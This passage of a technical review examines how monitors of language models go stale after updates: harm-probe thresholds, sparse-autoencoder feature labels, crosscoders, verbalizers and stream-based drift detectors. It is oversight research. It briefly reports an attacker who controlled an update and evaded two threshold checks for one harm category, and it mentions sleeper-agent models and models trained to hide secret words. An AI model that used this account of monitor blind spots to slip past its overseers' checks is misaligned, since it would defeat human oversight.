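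A looser target doesn't clearly help. Failures fell from eleven at a 1% target to six at 5%, where five cells failed closed and one failed open. Shire and Kim also ran a stricter test on seven of the first-phase updates, which counted an update as damaging only if the new model missed the target by clearly more than the old model already had. At 1%, only two of the seven updates counted as damaging, because a threshold set on 1,000 prompts is inaccurate to begin with, while at 5%, six did. A 5% threshold depends on about fifty prompts instead of ten, so it starts out more accurate, but Shire and Kim found that this does not fully explain why the two tests disagree.

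### The two-moment model

To explain the changes in the false-positive rate, Shire and Kim used only the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, which are the two moments in the model's name. Let these be $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The model assumes that each prompt stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean, so an old score $s$ becomes

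$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

The prompt sets off the alarm if $\tilde{s}$ reaches the threshold $T$. Solving for $s$ gives the equivalent condition on the old scores:

$$s \ge \mu_0 + (T - \mu_1)\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

In the example at the start, the right-hand side is $0 + (2.33 - 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66$, the same threshold as before. The predicted false-positive rate is the share of real old scores above this value. The distribution of scores has to keep the same shape apart from the shift and the stretch, but it doesn't have to be a bell curve.

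Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second phase before they had any of its test scores. The predictions covered 63 cells, with nine updates at seven layers each. The model accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the cells. In many of them the rate had barely changed, so they were easy to fit. Among the 22 cells where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that accurate in 77%.

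The change in spread matters a great deal. A simpler model that includes only the shift succeeded in 41% of those 22 cells. In the example, the shift alone would raise the false-positive rate to 3.4%, and the change in spread raises it further, to 4.8%.

The model explains a change after the fact, because the new mean and standard deviation come from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it calculates. But its success suggests that many of these failures are simple. If the benign scores have mostly shifted and stretched, an overseer can restore the target false-positive rate by setting a new threshold, without retraining the probe.

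### The estimated-rate check

The same two moments give a quick test that an overseer can run after an update. They pass the stored benign prompts through the new model, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and estimate how much the false-positive rate has changed:

$$G = \frac{\bar{\Phi}\left((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{\bar{\Phi}\left((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)}.$$

Here $\bar{\Phi}(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above $z$. If there are several probes, the check averages their ratios. It raises a flag if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the first update in the example,

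$$G = \frac{\bar{\Phi}(1.66)}{\bar{\Phi}(2.33)} = \frac{0.0481}{0.0099} \approx 4.9,$$

so the check correctly reports that the threshold has failed closed. For the second update $G$ is about 0.08, and the check reports that it has failed open.

Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 first-phase cells, which covered every second layer of each model. On average, about 103 of them were damaged, meaning that the threshold had failed open or closed. The moments came from one set of benign prompts and the true rates from another. They compared the check with three alternatives:

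- A direct count of how many stored benign prompts cross the threshold before and after the update.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between the old and new distributions of scores.
- A rule built from Duan's criteria, which raises a flag if the AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
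| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises so many false alarms because it also detects changes too small to matter at the threshold. If every benign score in the example rose by 0.2, the false-positive rate would go from 1% to 1.7%, which is less than double. With 1,000 prompts, the test would still detect the shift at the usual 5% significance level.

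The direct count did about as well as the estimate, is easier to explain, and needs no bell curve. Its result can differ from the rate on new prompts because only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts start above the threshold. An overseer can easily compute both the count and the estimate from the same scores.

Neither of them uses harmful prompts. Suppose the benign scores in the example stay the same, but the mean harmful score falls from 3 to 2. Detection drops from 75% to 37%, while $G$ stays at 1. The AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.921, so in this case the AUROC rule would catch a failure that the estimated-rate check misses. An overseer with labelled harmful prompts should therefore also run them through the new model and count how many still cross the threshold.

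### Predictions that failed

Shire and Kim recorded 107 predictions in their own repository, most of them before the relevant results existed. Sixty-nine held, 32 turned out wrong or unsupported, and six were withdrawn, undefined or inconclusive. At least half of the wrong predictions overestimated an effect.

They expected the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B to be fairly mild, since both are base models, and predicted a false-positive rate of at most about three times the target. They counted this prediction as failed. They also expected longer fine-tuning to do more damage, but in every LoRA experiment the damage was greatest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400.

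When Shire and Kim added a constant to every score on the updated models, the two-moment model predicted the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in only 66% of cases, although they had expected at least 80%. All of its errors occurred when the constant was negative. In the same test, the estimated-rate check flagged 95% of damaged cells but cleared only 57% of undamaged ones. Shire and Kim suspected that the highest benign scores were more extreme than a bell curve predicts. Three of their four tests were consistent with this explanation, but the fourth was not, so the cause remains uncertain.

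Shire and Kim had also predicted that no single attacker could evade both the estimated-rate check and the AUROC rule. An attacker who controlled the update evaded both for one of three targeted categories of harm, in three of five attempts. The attack lowered detection for that category and left most other scores alone, so neither the benign average nor the overall ranking moved enough to trigger either check. Labelled harmful prompts from each category did reveal the attack, but Shire and Kim did not test an attacker who knew about those prompts.

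### Why Duan found large falls in AUROC

Duan's frozen probes often lost at least 0.05 of AUROC after fine-tuning, whereas none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells did. Both results can be right, because the studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Duan | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Quantization, LoRA and QLoRA | Public releases and steps of post-training |
| Monitors | Harmful requests, personal data, high stakes, refusal | Harmful prompts |
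| What the probe reads | Last token of the prompt | Average over the prompt or the user's message |
| Training prompts per probe | Up to 595 | 3,200 |
| Regularization | Strength not reported | Strong, chosen on held-out prompts |
| Layer | Six fixed layers | The best layer on the old model |

Regularization penalizes large weights, which discourages a probe from relying heavily on small details of its training data. Those details may be the first to move when the model changes. Shire and Kim repeated their measurements with the much weaker default regularization of a common software library. The largest fall in AUROC at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157, which suggests that regularization matters. The choice of layer matters too, since even the well-regularized probes lost far more at their worst layer than at their best. Still, for most updates in the first phase, every layer lost less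 than 0.05.

They also repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the prompt. The largest fall in AUROC was then 0.048, almost enough to meet Duan's criterion for a large drop, compared with 0.004 in the original version. The thresholds failed open in three cells and closed in none, whereas with averaging they had failed open in one and closed in two. The layers and the regularization changed along with the position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, but the result agrees with Laubrock's finding that probes transfer badly at the last token. *Before the Last Token* reports that this position is weak even when the model stays the same, because evidence that a prompt is unsafe often appears earlier in the text and a probe at the end can no longer detect it.

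LoRA alone doesn't seem to explain Duan's results. In Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs, the median fall in AUROC was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's 0.037. Shire and Kim used a different model, different prompts and only one monitor, and any of these differences could account for the gap. In particular, they tested nothing like Duan's personal-data monitor, which did worst.

Nobody has separately tested the effect of the number of training prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows that a small training set and weak regularization don't always lead to a large fall, because its stable probes were trained on at most 450 prompts with the weak default regularization.

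In Duan's data, AUROC also seems to understate the damage to a strict monitor. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Unlike the threshold failures that Shire and Kim measured, this loss remains even if the overseer sets a new threshold for the updated model. It means that some benign prompts now outrank harmful ones at the very top of the scale, where a strict threshold has to separate them. The 10-point figure is rough because each of Duan's test sets had at most about 150 benign prompts, and 1% of that is one or two prompts.

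## Whether labelled features keep their meaning

After a model update, an overseer who relies on a dictionary of labelled features needs to check both that the dictionary still describes the activations and that the labels still describe the features.

### From activations to labels

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list. In the common TopK design,

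$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and training reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. A dictionary might have 65,536 features, of which 100 are active at any token. At the end of "the oil in the pan caught fire", the two strongest features might be "cooking", with a value of 4.1, and "danger", with a value of 2.7.

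Training produces the directions without labelling them. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, generated the labels automatically. For each feature, they picked ten documents on which its strength varied, highlighted the words where it was active, and asked a language model to describe it in at most 20 words. To test this label, they gave it to the model with 50 documents and asked how strongly the feature would respond to each. The label's score is the rank correlation between the model's guesses and the true strengths.

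They then built a detector of AI-written text from the features whose labels scored above 0.7. It adds up the feature strengths with fixed weights, so a list of labels can explain each verdict. In peer reviews, one useful feature marked double colons after bold headings. It appeared in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people.

Labels written this way tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the documents, the label will probably just be "Tom", and it will get a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the features they examined had labels that were too broad to some degree. A label like this can fail as soon as the monitor is used on text that the original documents didn't cover, even if the model hasn't been updated.

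### Old features in new contexts

An update can move activations in directions that the dictionary doesn't contain. This raises the reconstruction error, which an overseer can measure without labels. But an update can also change when a feature is active. If the "danger" direction starts to appear whenever somebody asks about the dose of a medicine, the dictionary will still reconstruct those activations accurately, and the overseer will see the "danger" label on harmless questions.

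In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning causes many changes of this second kind. They trained dictionaries on six base models, two each from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. They applied the dictionaries unchanged to the chat versions and measured the share of the activations' variance that their reconstructions missed. Switching the base model's input from web text to chats raised this share by about 5%, more than the further 2–3% added by switching to the chat model's weights. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little accuracy, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

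One explanation would be that chat training hardly changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through both versions of the model and kept only the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the dictionary's squared error on the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two versions' activations, so it captured part of the change. But it used a different set of features to do so. The number of features active in both versions, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each version, the two shared about 18 to 67.

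Some of this turnover may not matter. A small change in the activations can push weak features in or out of the top 100, and the study has no baseline for how often that happens. Its case study of refusal is better evidence that changes in old features can matter.

In Gemma-2-2B's chat model, a single direction largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues looked for the 64 dictionary features that were most active on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five features were on both lists. They then approximated the refusal direction with a weighted sum of the features on each list:

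| | Features found in the chat model | Features found in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after removing the approximation | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

All of these features came from a dictionary trained only on the base model. Yet of the 64 that best separate harmful from harmless instructions in the chat model, 59 were not on the base model's list. An overseer who had chosen features for a harm detector using the base model would have picked mostly the wrong ones for the chat model. Some of the difference may be due to formatting, because the chat model received its usual template and the base model a plainer one. A cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained,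 so the old dictionary may lack something that chat training added.

### Why a good reconstruction isn't enough

A reconstruction score compares $x$ with $\hat{x}$, regardless of which text produced $x$. If an update made the model use its "cooking" direction for legal questions and its "legal" direction for recipes, the score could stay the same while both labels became wrong.

Fine-tuning the dictionary on the new model doesn't solve this problem. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain why with a linear autoencoder, a simplified dictionary without the sparsity rule. Let the columns of $W$ be its feature directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. It rebuilds $x$ as $WW^{\top}x$. Now rotate the directions among themselves with a matrix $Q$, so that $W' = WQ$. Then

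$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

so every reconstruction is the same as before. But the feature strengths change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$.

Suppose the old features are "French" and "legal", and a rotation of 45° mixes them:

| Text | French | Legal | New feature 1 | New feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| English contract | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
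| French contract | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| English novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither new feature identifies French by itself. The first has the same strength on a French novel and an English contract, and the second is zero on both a French contract and an English novel. The old labels no longer apply, but a probe that reads both features can still recover the old "French" strength by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$.

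Gupte and colleagues saw something similar in a real model. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, for five generations, each on text that the previous generation had written. A control model trained for as long on real text. The original dictionary reconstructed activations less well with each generation, relative to the control. Fine-tuning the dictionary closed most of this gap. Probes that read all of the dictionary's features then worked about as well as on the control, but probes limited to the best one, two or five features remained worse. An overseer who watches single features would have lost accuracy that the reconstruction score didn't show.

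The result was weaker in a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The original dictionary still worked well at an early layer but poorly at a late one, and fine-tuning the dictionary largely repaired the small probes too. Training only on a model's own output is an unusually damaging update. After five generations, Pythia's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts real text) was 2.13 times the control's. Every figure is a comparison with the control, so the study doesn't measure any staleness that ordinary further training caused in both.

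Reinforcement learning may disrupt features less. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that a frozen dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept high reconstruction quality during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and that the 1,000 most frequently active features stayed largely the same. These results suggest that the dictionary still fit the model, but a feature can stay equally frequent while responding to different texts.

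In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary on activations from a small Qwen model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature had the same direction throughout. Reinforcement learning on mathematics substantially changed the average strength of only about ten features at a late layer. Most of those that grew stronger marked formatting, such as breaks between steps. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 training steps.

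### Dictionaries for two models at once

Instead of applying an old dictionary to a new model, researchers can train one dictionary on both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. It receives both models' activations for the same token and computes a single list of feature strengths $f_j$. Each model has its own decoder, so feature $j$ has one direction in the base model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$, and another in the chat model, $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. The original version minimizes

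$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right).$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive by penalizing each one in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its two directions.

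If a feature is useless for rebuilding the base model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the lengths:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

A feature counts as shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, as chat-only above 0.9, and as base-only below 0.1. For example, lengths of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model give a $\Delta_j$ of 0.55, so the feature is shared. If the base length is 0.05 instead, $\Delta_j$ is 0.975, so the feature is chat-only and looks like something that chat training added.

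### Features that only look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty can make shared features look new.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and is best reconstructed with a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If $a$ is the best length for reconstruction and $\lambda d$ is the penalty on the learned length $d$, minimizing $(d - a)^2 + \lambda d$ gives $d = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the chat length becomes 0.7 and the base length becomes 0. $\Delta_j$ is then 1, so the feature counts as chat-only. Without the penalty, $\Delta_j$ would have been 0.85, too low for that category.

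The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder stores one concept twice, as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If the concept has strength 1 and length 1 in both models, a shared feature adds $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$ to the penalty. Two separate features add $1 + 1 = 2$, so the penalty does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

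To detect both problems, they tested how well a supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They scaled the feature's chat contribution by the number $\beta$ that best fitted those activations, repeated this for the chat model's activations, and divided the first $\beta$ by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models use it equally. Applying the test separately to the base reconstruction and to its leftover error shows which problem occurred, because a shrunken feature appears in the error and a decoupled one in the reconstruction.

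In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed this test. The remedy was BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text. Without the penalty, training doesn't push a direction's length towards zero, and a concept stored twice takes up two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only features it found were genuine, and many had clear meanings, such as "the user has stated something false".

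Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta_j$, split them in half by $\Delta_j$, and added each half separately to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens of a response (not counting the very first), the half with the higher $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a high $\Delta_j$ did not identify the more important features. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which also compare related models, use BatchTopK because of these artifacts.

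Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs, according to Minder and colleagues. This may explain why they found chat-only refusal features in the same model where Galichin and colleagues found old refusal features. Suppose the base model uses a direction for news about crime, and after chat training the same direction also responds to harmful requests. On those requests, the base model's activation has no component in that direction, so a crosscoder may store the direction as chat-only. A frozen dictionary would show that it is an old direction in a new context.

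Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake and miss features that belong to only one model. Training rewards each feature for helping to rebuild both models' activations, which favours shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters this with the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for model A, some for model B, and leaves the rest shared. The decoder can't use A's features to rebuild B's activations, or B's features to rebuild A's.

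In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than making an unnecessary check. On real models, they compared different families, such as Llama and Qwen, rather than two versions of one model. After a small update, there may be few exclusive features to find, and the reserved places could fill up with false positives.

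Even correctly classified features can be hard to use. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to activate often and respond to several unrelated things. The length rule works less well when the models are very different. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and found no clear division between shared and exclusive features.

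Another approach, stage-wise model diffing, updates the old dictionary in stages. Anthropic researchers described it in the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2024. They fine-tune the original dictionary on the new training data or on the updated model, and track how each feature changes. Comparing the stages separates the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. They tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and it isolated features linked to the bad behaviour. It needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them, whereas a crosscoder can compare unrelated models. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so the old labels can be carried over, but Gupte and colleagues' results suggest checking them first.

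### Turning activations into words

Some tools produce words directly, without a fixed list of features. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that shows a model's provisional prediction of the next token partway through its computation. For each layer $\ell$, the tuned lens fits a map $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ that converts the layer's activations $h$ into the form that the final layer produces. The model's own output step then turns the result into probabilities for the next token.

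Belrose and colleagues fitted these maps on LLaMA 13B and used them unchanged on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the maps' predictions diverged from Vicuna's final predictions by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of maps fitted on Vicuna itself, and on chats the difference was not significant. This is good evidence that the maps can still work after fine-tuning, but it covers only one pair of models. The lens also used Vicuna's own output step, so it was not entirely frozen.

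Verbalizers, such as the natural-language autoencoders that Dingeto used, describe an activation in free text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied autoencoders built for four models to fine-tuned versions of those models. Most of these versions had learned to hide a secret word, with 20 words for each model. The table shows how far fine-tuning moved the activations, in units of the typical spread between neutral prompts, and the change in the share of variance that the descriptions explained.

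| Original model | Movement, prompts about the secret | Change in score, prompts about the secret | Change in score, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

The Llama verbalizer would have seemed nearly unaffected if tested only on neutral prompts, but it degraded much more on the subject that fine-tuning had changed. The Qwen verbalizer worked on lightly fine-tuned models but was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens.

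These scores measure reconstruction, not whether the descriptions are true. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested the descriptions more directly by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned one's and describing the difference. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the models. But they also mentioned "book" for many models with a different secret word, so finding "book" in a description is only weak evidence that it is the secret word.

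Retraining a verbalizer on the updated model can make it worse. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains one kind of verbalizer, a language model that answers questions about activations, such as what tone a system prompt requested. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, compared oracles on versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a version hiding a different word and 35% for one trained on a version hiding the same word.

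The last of these oracles still had the information. A probe could find the hidden word in the oracle's own activations, and removing part of its fine-tuning from the middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers. The effect was much smaller for versions trained to refuse all questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle. An overseer who retrains an oracle should therefore keep the old one and compare the two oracles' answers, especially about anything that was present throughout the retraining data.

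### Checking one label

Suppose a company detects personal data with a feature labelled "home address", and then fine-tunes its model to be more careful about privacy. The overseer can check the label in four steps:

1. Run the same stored texts through the old and new models, and encode both sets of activations with the unchanged dictionary.
2. Collect the texts on which the feature is strongest in each model, along with some on which it is weaker.
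3. Mix the texts together and ask somebody who doesn't know which model each came from whether it fits the label.
4. Compare the share that fits before and after. If it has fallen, write a new label from the new texts.

Here is an invented result with eight texts, where the detector raises an alarm above a strength of 5:

| Text | Contains an address? | Strength before | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
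| Send the parcel to 14 Mill Lane. | Yes | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| She lives at 220 Oak Street. | Yes | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Our house is 5 King's Road. | Yes | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Deliver it to 9 Hill View. | Yes | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| What is my neighbour's phone number? | No | 0.4 | 8.6 |
| Can you find out where she works? | No | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Who has been reading my messages? | No | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| The train leaves at five. | No | 0.1 | 0.0 |

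Before the update, the four texts that activate the feature most strongly all contain an address. Afterwards only one of the top four does, and a better label would be "questions about private information". The detector now misses three of the four addresses. Yet it still raises four alarms, and the feature's average strength is still 4.3, so neither figure would have revealed the change.

The stored texts need to include some about the subject of the update. Without the three questions about privacy, the overseer would see that the feature had stopped responding to most addresses, but not what it responds to now. The overseer also needs enough texts to rule out chance, since even a fall from 19 fitting texts in 20 to 15 in 20 could easily be luck. A language model can extend the check to thousands of texts by repeating Dugan and colleagues' test with the old label and the new strengths.

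Nobody can do this by hand for 65,536 features after every update, so the features that a detector uses should come first. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) suggests how to choose others. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning has moved the activations, then uses the original dictionary to identify the features most affected. An overseer could also rank the same texts by each feature's strength in both models, and prioritize the features whose rankings have changed most. In the example, that would put "home address" near the top, even though its average strength hasn't changed.

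## Detecting staleness from a stream of disagreements

Checking a feature's label takes human judgement, but an overseer can check some explanations automatically, because they predict what the model will do. If a surrogate tree predicts that the robot will brake, the overseer can soon see whether it does. For each input, the overseer records $d_t = 1$ if the explanation's prediction differs from the model's output, and $d_t = 0$ if they match. The average of these numbers is the disagreement rate, which is 1 minus the fidelity on those inputs.

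Research on data streams has produced many methods for detecting a rise in a classifier's errors. Most need true labels, which often arrive late or not at all. When the overseer tests an explanation's predictions of a model's output, the output itself is the true label, so these methods can run without human labelling. The same approach works for a stored counterfactual, which predicts the model's decision on a particular input, and for a probe that predicts whether the model will refuse.

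This method doesn't work for a probe that flags harmful prompts, because whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on how the model responds. For that probe, the overseer needs stored labelled prompts, or at least the estimated-rate check on benign ones. Probes for a hidden state such as deception are even harder to check, because no single output shows whether the probe was right.

A steady disagreement rate can also hide a change. Suppose a tree is wrong about the robot in 3% of states, all in empty aisles. After an update, the tree is right about those states but wrong in another 3%, all close to people. The disagreement rate is still 3%. Hinder and colleagues point out more generally that a detector that monitors a model's loss can miss any drift that leaves the loss unchanged. An overseer can keep a separate stream for each important branch of the tree, though each stream then collects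 data more slowly.

### Three detectors

Suppose a tree has disagreed with the robot in 3% of 4,000 decisions, and then an update raises the rate to 9%. The delays below assume that the observed rates match the true ones, so real delays would vary around these values.

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method in 2004. It works like this:

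1. After item $i$, calculate the disagreement rate so far, $p_i$, and its standard error, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$.
2. If $p_i + s_i$ is the lowest value yet, store the pair as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
3. If $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, issue a warning and start saving examples.
4. If $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$, declare drift and train a replacement on the saved examples.

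In the robot example, $p_{\min}$ is 0.03 and $s_{\min}$ is 0.0027, so the method declares drift when $p_i + s_i$ reaches 0.0381. It gives a warning after about 185 new decisions and declares drift after about 390. But $p_i$ averages over the whole history, so a long stable record slows detection. With 40,000 earlier decisions, detecting the same rise would take about 1,160 new ones.

In the original tests, the method greatly reduced a decision tree's error when the correct labels suddenly reversed. On one artificial dataset, the final error fell from 0.490 to 0.081. The method correctly detected no drift in census data from a single point in time. It did little for a simple linear classifier, whose error on one noisy dataset was 0.384 without it and 0.386 with it.

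The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far each new item lies above the running mean. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, describe it along with several relatives. With $\bar d_t$ for the mean of the first $t$ items, and an allowance $c$ for changes too small to matter, the test calculates

$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(d_t - \bar d_t - c\right), \qquad PH_T = m_T - \min_{t \le T} m_t,$$

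and raises an alarm when $PH_T$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. While the rate is steady, each item lowers $m_T$ by $c$ on average, so $m_T$ stays near its minimum. After the robot's update, each decision adds almost $0.06 - c$ at first, and less as the running mean catches up. With $c = 0.005$ and $\lambda = 20$, the alarm comes after about 380 decisions. Doubling $\lambda$ to 40 prevents many false alarms but delays the true one to about 805. If the rate rises so slowly that it stays within $c$ of the running mean, the test won't detect it.

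ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't need a threshold of this kind. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent items and considers ways to split the window into an older part with $n_0$ items and a newer part with $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least $\epsilon_{\text{cut}}$, it drops the older part. In its simplest form,

$$\epsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}, \qquad n = n_0 + n_1.$$

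This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and the $n$ inside the logarithm allows for the many possible splits. Take two equal parts of $N$ items, one at 3% and the other at 9%, with $\delta = 0.01$. Then $m = N/2$, and ADWIN detects the change when

$$0.06 \ge \sqrt{\frac{\ln(800N)}{N}},$$

which first holds at about $N = 4{,}170$. (The survey by Gama and colleagues prints $m$ at twice this size. That would cut the answer to about 1,980, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't support the lower threshold.)

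Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events, so ADWIN's other form uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of the items in the window:

$$\epsilon_{\text{cut}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\sigma^2 \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}} + \frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

Over both parts the disagreement rate is 6%, so $\sigma^2 = 0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.0564$. Now about 1,350 items in each part are enough. An overseer who already has 4,000 old items needs even fewer new ones:

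| Detector | New items before the alarm, after 4,000 old ones |
|---|---|
| Drift Detection Method | 390 |
| Page-Hinkley, $\lambda = 20$ | 380 |
| Page-Hinkley, $\lambda = 40$ | 805 |
| ADWIN, with the variance | 630 |
| ADWIN, Hoeffding form | 4,360 |

This isn't a ranking, because the settings allow different numbers of false alarms. ADWIN does have a practical advantage for repairs. After it drops the old items, its window contains roughly the data since the change, which the overseer needs to fit a new tree.

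### STUDD

The closest existing method to this use of disagreements is STUDD (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), which is designed to detect when a deployed classifier has gone out of date, without collecting new labels. The researchers trained the classifier, the teacher, on the first 500 or 1,000 items of a stream, then trained a student on the same items to predict the teacher's outputs. Both were random forests of 100 trees. They then used the Page-Hinkley test to monitor how often the student and teacher disagreed. After an alarm, they obtained a new batch of labels and retrained both models.

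They compared STUDD with nine other methods on 19 standard streams. One of those methods applied the same Page-Hinkley test to the teacher's real errors, with every label available immediately. The table shows five of the streams. Accuracy is given as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level predictions and 1 for perfect ones. The label columns show the labels used for training as a share of the stream, which can exceed 100% because the batches overlap.

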